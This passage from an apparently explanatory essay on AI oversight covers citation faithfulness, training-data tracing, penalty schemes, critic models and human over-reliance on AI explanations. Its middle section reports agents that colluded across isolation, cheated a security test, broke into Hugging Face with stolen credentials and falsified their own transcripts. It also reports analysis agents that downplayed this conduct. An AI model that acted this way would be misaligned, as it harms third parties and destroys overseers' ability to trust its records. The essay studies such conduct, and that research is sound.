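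The researchers therefore gave the assembling agent the copied passages instead of the notes. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Simply telling the agent not to use uncited information raised recall almost as much. Both recall gains could be partly chance, since they are only slightly larger than the standard errors of about four points. The AI judge used to trace errors agreed exactly with human reviewers on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

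### Evidence for a claim and the source of a text

Even perfect citations would not show whether an essay is plagiarized. A plagiarist can cite good evidence for every claim and leave out the book the essay was copied from. GopherCite's raters would have had no reason to mark down a copied answer, because an answer that closely follows its source is easy to support.

The incentives also differ, since an agent's score usually rises when it cites evidence but falls when it names the book it copied. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models to include citations in their research proposals, the models typically listed a few well-known papers. An expert would have to search the literature again to find the missing sources.

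A citation may not show which sources the agent used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. A model can also answer from memory and then look for a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

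Rewarding correct answers does not seem to make citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, compared a language model with three search agents trained from it using rewards for correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. The search agents did no better than the original model, and one did slightly worse.

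### Tracing text back to training data

When an agent reproduces a text from its training data, a record of its steps will not show the source, so the evaluator needs another way to find it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that searches all the training data of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The training data for the largest of these models consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

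The tool is fast because the researchers sorted the data in advance. They listed every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it, much like a dictionary. To find a phrase, a computer can then repeatedly halve the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries. OLMoTrace uses this index in several stages:

1. It finds the longest passages in the model's response that appear word for word in the training data.
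2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, favouring long passages with uncommon words. For a response of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by their similarity to the whole conversation.

The first three stages took an average of 4.46 seconds per response. An evaluator with this index can therefore check for exact copying against a library far too large to read.

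An OLMoTrace match does not prove that the model learned the passage from the matching document. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction, but the model could have learned a phrase like that from many places. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true. The tool also needs the full training data, which most developers do not publish.

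Small changes to the text can defeat this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving only short fragments that many programs share. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another tracing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. The novel-writing system that Taylor and colleagues imagined in 2016 also made small changes to get past a text search.

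Researchers can also train a model to name its own sources. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives every training document an identifier, then trains the model on examples that pair an answer with the identifier of the document the knowledge came from. These examples cover only some of the documents, so the researchers can test whether the model names the right source for the others.

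This is close to training a model to disclose what it borrowed, but it covers only where a fact came from, not whether the model copied someone's wording or ideas. Unlike a plagiarist, the model also has no incentive to withhold the identifier.

### Deterring copying without an explanation

Saunders' "improbable oversight" combines rare checks with large penalties, so nobody needs to explain the action. The penalty is proportional to 1/p, where p is the evaluator's chance of catching a forbidden action.

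Suppose that p is 1/1000 and the penalty is 1,000 points. In the earlier essay example, secretly borrowed work scores 0.9 and original work scores 0.8. The expected reward for secret borrowing is now

0.999 × 0.9 − 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ −0.1.

A penalty of 100 would be just enough to make original work the better choice. Saunders sets it higher so that a forbidden action is worse than doing nothing, which scores 0. The expected loss from the penalty is always one point because the penalty is inversely proportional to p.

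A commenter on Saunders' proposal raised the concern that an agent may never encounter the penalty in training. If p, the chance of catching each copied essay, is 1/1000, an agent that copies 1,000 essays has a 37% chance of never being caught, and one that copies 5,000 has a chance below 1%. The commenter was more worried about cases where p is less than one in a billion, because training would then produce the same agent as if there were no penalty.

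Rare penalties also slow learning. By the commenter's formula, the number of examples an agent needs is roughly the variance of the reward divided by the square of the acceptable error. In the 1/1000 case, the variance is about 1,000, so estimating the reward for copying to within 0.1 would take about 100,000 copied essays.

Saunders replied that an agent able to understand how its reward works would not need to see the penalty, because it could calculate that copying would not increase its reward. The commenter answered that such an agent gets its goals from being trained by reward, so the penalty has to occur at some point during training. Saunders had also suggested showing the agent made-up cases of plagiarism with the appropriate penalties. But the agent might then learn to avoid only those kinds of plagiarism, and not methods that nobody had thought of.

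Saunders' reply is more plausible for today's language models than it was for the agents of 2016. In OpenAI's sandbagging test, a model gave wrong answers after merely reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. But if an agent tries copying and gets 0.9 each time without being caught, training will reinforce the copying regardless of what the agent has read about penalties.

Saunders also describes a version that gives the agent a reason to disclose its sources. The agent may attach a report to its action, and the action is forbidden only if some other explanation would make it look worse than the report does. An essay that lists all its sources is then allowed. With the earlier numbers, original work scores 0.8, openly borrowed work 0.3, and secretly borrowed work about −0.1. This is the order a designer would want, provided the agent learns about the penalty and the evaluator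 doesn't mistake original work for plagiarism.

Finding even part of the missing information makes the penalty much more practical. In the same discussion, a commenter points out that if the evaluator has a reliable record of the books the agent consulted, they can read only those books, or a random sample of them. If the agent consulted 20 books and copied one, checking a single random book catches it 5% of the time. A 20-point penalty is then enough to make the agent lose one point on average, and an agent that copied 100 essays would have less than a 1% chance of never being caught.

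## Explanations that point to flaws and exploits in code

A person judging a faulty program may miss the fault even with everything they need in front of them, whereas a person judging a plagiarized essay needs a book they don't have. An explainer can help by writing a critique, which points out a flaw in an output. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023), who worked on alignment at OpenAI, explained that this should work for code because, if someone names the faulty line and an input that makes it fail, checking the claim is much easier than finding the bug.

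A demonstrated bug proves that a program is faulty, but a critic's failure to find one is little evidence that the program is correct. Some demonstrations are also hard to check. Leike discussed a bug that appears only in a complicated test case, so the evaluator needs a second assistant to look for mistakes in the test.

### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI first tested trained critics on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models on human-written examples to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The same model learned both tasks, so any information it could use to recognize a mistake when summarizing should also be available to it when criticizing.

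The researchers then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some people worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest. The human writers made some of theirs misleading on purpose and wrote down the flaw they had planted.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
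| Average rating of these summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| How often people found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of people's objections that the misleading summary's writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid objections, in the last row, hardly changed, so the extra flaws were mostly real. This matters because people who see a list of objections might accept all of them. But people with critiques missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the additional objections were minor. The task was also fairly easy, taking people ten minutes at most, so the study does not show how much critiques help when people can't judge the work on their own.

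### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A critique can convey only what the model puts into words. To measure how much information is lost, Saunders and colleagues chose between two answers to the same question in two ways. In the first, they picked the answer that the model rated less likely to have a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a human judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and they picked the answer with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

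Using the probabilities to pick answers worked better for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, while using the critiques worked better for six-digit addition and reading comprehension questions. As models became more capable, the gap for summaries stayed about the same. This is more worrying because the comparison was set up in the critiques' favour. A human could reject bad critiques, so the model could try out objections it was unsure about.

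The researchers suggest that one reason the gap may be hard to close is that a model might recognize a writer's style and have learned that this person's summaries often contain flaws, without being able to identify the flaw in a particular summary. Christiano had worried about this kind of knowledge, which an agent picks up from regularities in its training data and can't pass on as a hint. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not help when a model can't describe the problem.

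### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code and from imitation to training by reward. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a model of the GPT-4 family that comments on programs written by ChatGPT. To reward a critic, someone has to know which bugs it should have found, and nobody has a complete list of the bugs in an ordinary program. The researchers therefore paid contractors to plant some:

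1. A contractor edits a program to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. They also check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the edited program, three from models and one based on their own description. They rate whether each critique includes the planted bug, whether it omits other serious problems, whether it contains invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it is overall.
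3. The researchers train a reward model to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. When the finished critic reviews a program, a search generates several critiques and selects one.

The planted bug gives contractors a specific flaw to look for. They agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained only on unedited programs did much worse in automated tests.

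An audience member at Leike's talk raised a weakness of planting bugs. An AI assistant might learn to recognize signs that someone has altered an answer, which would not help it find ordinary mistakes. McAleese and colleagues checked this by training separate models to tell edited programs from unedited ones. Small models did poorly but larger ones did better, so the edits left some traces. The researchers therefore also tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself and that people had already caught, which were more natural but usually easier to spot.

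### Bugs caught and bugs invented

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs, but it also invents more. The search in step 5 lets designers choose a balance without retraining the critic. Every comment in a critique is attached to a quoted piece of the program. The search forces the critic to begin a quotation, generates four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward-model scores, and extends each of these in four new ways. After four rounds it has produced 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, and it selects the one with the highest value of

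r + m × h,

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages, and m is a number the designers set. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a critique with two comments has r = 1.0 and one with five comments has r = 0.4. At m = 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. At m = 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance is best for an evaluator whose scores will train an agent. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of scores and train a separate agent for each setting, which was too expensive.

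"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" compared critiques from people alone, from CriticGPT alone, and from people who started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The people had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the people did. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

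People working alone invented the fewest bugs but wrote the least thorough critiques. People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT but more than people working alone. For a given number of false claims, these human-CriticGPT teams were more thorough than CriticGPT alone at any setting of its search.

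The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors checked the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison somewhat favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

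The programs in this study were short, and none spanned several files. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to quote and explain. They also warn that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that training an agent on consistently biased scores could make it worse.

### Reviewers in everyday use

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a trained reviewer on all its own code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. In October 2025, the reviewer also handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

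Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. This is fast, but a change can look correct and still break something in another file. OpenAI's reviewer can search all of a project's code and run it to test a suspicion. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved it further.

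The researchers deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs so that more of its comments would be right. They argue that developers stop using a tool that wastes their time, and that a tool nobody uses protects nobody. A comment is worth making if the following is positive:

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

For example, suppose that fixing a bug early saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes on average. At 30%, it loses 6 minutes, and the break-even point is 37.5%. But if fixing the bug early would save 600 minutes, the comment is worth making even at a 5% chance. A reviewer that requires the same confidence for every comment would therefore report too few of the worst bugs. OpenAI lets developers adjust the balance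 with written instructions.

Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure is 46% when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the whole pull request, and 53% when a person did. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex.

These figures suggest that many of the comments are useful, but they don't measure how many are correct. An author may ignore a real bug or make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer. The lower figure for Codex's code could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on it or that people take less care over code they didn't write. The figures also don't account for bugs the reviewer didn't mention.

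Trębacz and colleagues tested for missed bugs, using problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with only a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. It consistently found more of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's, and its results on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. But the test contains only problems that someone had already noticed, while the important flaws in informed oversight are those that only the agent knows about.

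The reviewer and Codex are also the same underlying model, so the reviewer may miss the same mistakes that Codex doesn't recognize when writing code. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, but say they have no clean way to measure this directly. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer finds real problems in Codex's code and in code written by people. So far, they consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

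They also advise against using one reviewer both to help people and to score an agent during training. Training can tolerate many false alarms from a reviewer, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more, and the reviewer can have extra information about what the task requires. A reviewer for developers often has to guess what the author intended, and it loses their trust if it guesses wrong. So the success of OpenAI's deployed reviewer is only indirect evidence of how well a critic would work in the training scheme Christiano had in mind.

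### Showing that an agent used a flaw

Running a program can usually settle a reviewer's claim that it is faulty. It is harder to show that an agent has exploited a flaw to get a high score. Suppose the designers of a mathematics test accidentally leave the answer file where an agent can open it. Anyone can prove that the flaw exists by opening the file. But a right answer from the agent doesn't show whether it solved the problem or copied the solution.

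To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs evidence of what the agent did, such as its written reasoning or a record of its commands. Reviewing this evidence sometimes works well. According to *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) by METR, a research organization that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let two outside researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

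The agents were taking a security test. Each had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string and submit it as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into in the specified way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had a general method for working out the correct string without doing the task.

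But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their actions and reject a string obtained this way. They spent days trying to deceive this scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the records, so submitting the string would have been enough.

The investigators showed that the agents had a working cheat, but they did not carefully examine which methods the agents used for their final answers. Many of the most important agents had stopped suddenly, probably because something outside the test shut them down, and some records lacked their endings. Scoring these runs fairly would require knowing which methods the agents used and how the runs ended.

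Estimates of misconduct also depend on whether investigators count intentions or actions. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying their own records. Earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%. The investigators found evidence that about 7% succeeded.

### What the investigators had to read

The evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, and 65,000 hours to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits.

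The investigators therefore had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000. The agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including attacks on Hugging Face, attempts to deceive people, and attempts to alter records. For each relevant entry, they explained what was happening and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

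Some of this work gave the investigators facts they could check. They picked 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent look for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. This was good evidence that the transcripts covered nearly all the agents involved. An earlier collection of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

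The investigators conclude that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help. But the help was often poor. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

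Other mistakes made the agents under investigation look better than they should have. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarized this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the same behaviour, suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

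Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. An explainer made from a copy of the agent shares its knowledge, but it may also share the tendencies that led the agent to misbehave. The investigators did not notice the analysis agents lying to them, but they are not confident they would have detected it.

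### Falsified and missing records

At least 96 transcripts show commands other than the ones the agent ran. Cotra explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that investigators could tell because the agents had not altered their reasoning. A transcript might show an agent planning to fake a command, followed by a command whose output made no sense. An evaluator with only the record of commands would have had much less evidence.

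The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. More skilful ones might leave no trace in a transcript, so the investigators can't rule them out. They think such falsifications are unlikely, because they would also expect to see some attempts of intermediate quality, and they found none. They also searched for attempts to deceive people and found only a few fairly weak examples, but rarer and more serious ones could still exist.

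The search for deception initially missed the faked commands. The investigators found them on their third visit, while following up other results, and only then searched for them specifically. Even this search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. As with Taylor and colleagues' unforeseen "third offence", the models found much more once someone knew what to ask.

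The investigation's limits left other gaps. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some agents communicated through channels that the investigators could see only in part. The investigators could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

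Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the investigators didn't learn parts of the story they now consider essential until almost the end of the investigation. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but each could read only a tiny fraction of the material at once, and their explanations were often overconfident. He thinks agents' ability to pursue large, harmful projects is growing faster than models' ability to help people understand them. He adds that these agents reasoned and communicated in words, which future agents may do much less.

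## Presenting the explanation to the human evaluator

An evaluator can give the wrong score even when the explainer has found the crucial fact. People may overlook an explanation, misunderstand it, or accept it when it is wrong. Researchers call this last error over-reliance. The evaluator's score depends partly on what the explainer presents, such as a verdict, an argument, a confidence score or a few quotations.

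### Dividing the work between an AI and people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini model had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label of three checkers as correct.

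They also trained an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence. If 30 of 40 usable runs gave the verdict "accurate", the AI's confidence was 75%.

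The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, who were not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote (the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the vote). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving people those 280 sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people could also see the AI's evidence.

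The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, so the gain could be smaller on new sentences. The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 sentences still had the wrong label. The published figures imply that roughly three quarters of these errors were labels that the AI gave with high confidence and no person checked.

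### Evidence without a verdict

To find out which parts of the AI's output helped, Jain and colleagues divided people into ten groups. One group worked without help, and each of the other nine saw a different version of the output. The table gives the accuracy of individuals in three of the groups on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
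|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right but much worse than people without help when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. Showing quotations was the only version that significantly improved overall accuracy, because it did no harm when the AI was wrong, though it helped less when the AI was right.

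Over-reliance was clearest when people saw a verdict with apparent support for it, either a confidence score or the evidence and reasoning. People who saw a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, were also less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, but those differences could be due to chance. People who see only quotations have to draw their own conclusions, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations can still be correct and useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

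Raw search results without selected quotations made little difference, so the AI's choice of quotations seems to have mattered. Showing two opposing arguments didn't help either. Accuracy in that group was 64.9%, and people may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other version. The AI wasn't trained to argue both sides, so this was a weaker test than the debates that helped judges answer questions about stories they had not read.

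People over-relied on the assistant even though both the tutorial and the display warned them that it made mistakes. In a separate test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of anyone who reached 80% accuracy, but people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong. People also took longer with every kind of help than without it.

### When evaluators get better at the task

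The 91.3% result came from a follow-up round open to previous participants. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to it.

A later round with more experienced people supports this. Without help, individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences they reached 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the full output, including verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. When the uncertain sentences were sent to people, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations.

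Results from beginners may overstate how much an explainer would help professional evaluators, who would get plenty of practice scoring an agent's actions. But these fact-checkers could search the web themselves, and practice probably made them better at searching. Practice would help less with detecting plagiarism, where the evaluator lacks the source.

### A fluent explanation or the original passages

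An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a much weaker model. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and others saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had written after reading the same paragraphs. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

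| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation with a verdict | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the paragraphs. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the paragraphs. But with the accuracies in the table, people are right more often with the explanation than with the paragraphs only if the explainer's verdicts are right more than about 70% of the time.

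Showing people the paragraphs along with the explanation did not solve the problem. They took slightly longer than with the paragraphs alone, but their accuracy on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong was 43%, compared with 54% without the explanation.

People who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 rejected the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave places of death and burial that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave people with fewer clues when the verdict is wrong.

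Showing explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance, but it also reduced accuracy when the single explanation would have been right. GPT-3.5 could argue for a falsehood by inventing a fact. For example, one claim was that Joe Torre had the third most wins of any baseball manager, when he had the fifth most. GPT-3.5 argued for the claim by repeating that he ranked third and against it by stating that he ranked fifth, so a reader without the source could not tell which number was right.

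### Results from hundreds of experiments

Explanations have a poor record in the wider research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

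Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One research team used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with AI help 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI help 69%.

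Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI. If so, this is a problem for informed oversight, because evaluators need an explainer most when they are bad at judging the action themselves. DeepMind's approach partly avoids this problem by finding cases where people still do better than the AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, examined 420 papers on generative AI, most of them new. It again found that people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). This time, improvements over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations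 may differ from the others in other ways. People can also improve on their own performance by copying an AI that is better than they are.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a route to the exit. If the AI just says "yes", a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. They can then catch the AI's mistakes even if it is worse at mazes than they are.

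Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results. In 21 of them, people and AI together failed to beat whichever of the two did better alone. In three more they succeeded, but they also succeeded when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The remaining five were clear successes, and in all five the explanation helped people verify the answer. This fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public.

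Most of the unsuccessful explanations showed which words or facts had influenced the AI. Suppose an AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The evaluator can't check the answer from that highlight alone, and has to read the rest of the review to learn that the reviewer thought the film was terrible. For other questions, highlighted text can be enough to check the answer. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm settles it.

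Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its verifiability. A route drawn through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, even if the AI found the answer some other way. But an evaluator needs a faithful explanation to judge the agent's conduct, such as whether it solved a problem or copied the answer.

An explanation may also let the evaluator confirm a claim but not refute it. For example, a drawn route that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution. Nor does a route to one exit show that this exit is the nearest, so Fok and Weld predict that the AI would have to show the shortest routes to all the exits. The same problem arises in verifying that an essay is original.

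An explanation can also help people verify something by showing them where to look. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system. Some of the doctors said they would call a pharmacist or the doctor on duty. The study did not test whether such steps led to better decisions.

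Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of over-reliance, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as a mistake. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, an unsure person should accept the AI's answer, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person relies on whichever of the two is more likely to be right. By this standard, it was reasonable for people to trust GPT-3.5 in the experiment by Si and colleagues, because accepting every verdict would have made them right 78% of the time, more than the 74% they achieved. On DeepMind's 280 uncertain sentences, people were more accurate than the AI, so deferring to it was a bad strategy.

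Designers can't measure how informative an explainer is just by asking evaluators, because people's own impressions are a poor guide to how much an explanation has helped them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy.

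### Measuring what an explanation adds

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to estimate how useful an explanation could be before anyone tests it on people. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with each correct answer and always makes the best choice. R is this decision-maker's average score. X stands for all the details of a case, A for the judgement a person makes without the explanation, and Z for the explanation. Three differences are then informative:

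- **R(X) − R(nothing)** is the most anyone could gain from studying the case instead of relying on how common each answer is.
- **R(A and Z) − R(A)** is what the explanation could add to what the person's judgement already reveals.
- **The actual difference** is how much better people score with the explanation than without it.

Designers who test explainers without considering what evaluators already know could choose the wrong one. Suppose that 50 of 100 essays are copies. An evaluator correctly identifies 20 of the copies and calls everything else original, so they judge 70 essays correctly. One explainer exposes the same 20 copies, and another exposes 10 different ones. The second is more useful to this evaluator because it raises their total to 80, while the first adds nothing. But the first would score higher if each were tested alone, because an ideal decision-maker would judge 70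 essays correctly with it and only 60 with the second.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has all the information the explainer used. An explanation can then help real people only because they don't make full use of that information, as when a reader has the whole program but misses a bug. But if the explainer has access to a library or to the agent's activations and the evaluator doesn't, the explanation can contain information that is new to the evaluator.

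The researchers applied the method to two published experiments. In the first, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the possible gain over guessing, and explanations could supply 26% to 39% of the rest. People improved by 10 percentage points when they saw highlighted words and by 8 when they saw similar reviews, but they also improved by 7 points when the highlighting was random. This may be because any highlighting made people trust the AI more, which helps when the AI is better at the task than they are.

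In the second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure, although they did the analysis after the results were available.

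A third test was closer to AI oversight. The researchers trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A judge then saw descriptions of one model's most important internal features and had to say which data that model was trained on. Three features contained nearly all the information needed, but showing them improved the judge's accuracy by only 2 points, and showing five improved it by 4. The judge was a language model standing in for a person, so human evaluators might do better or worse.

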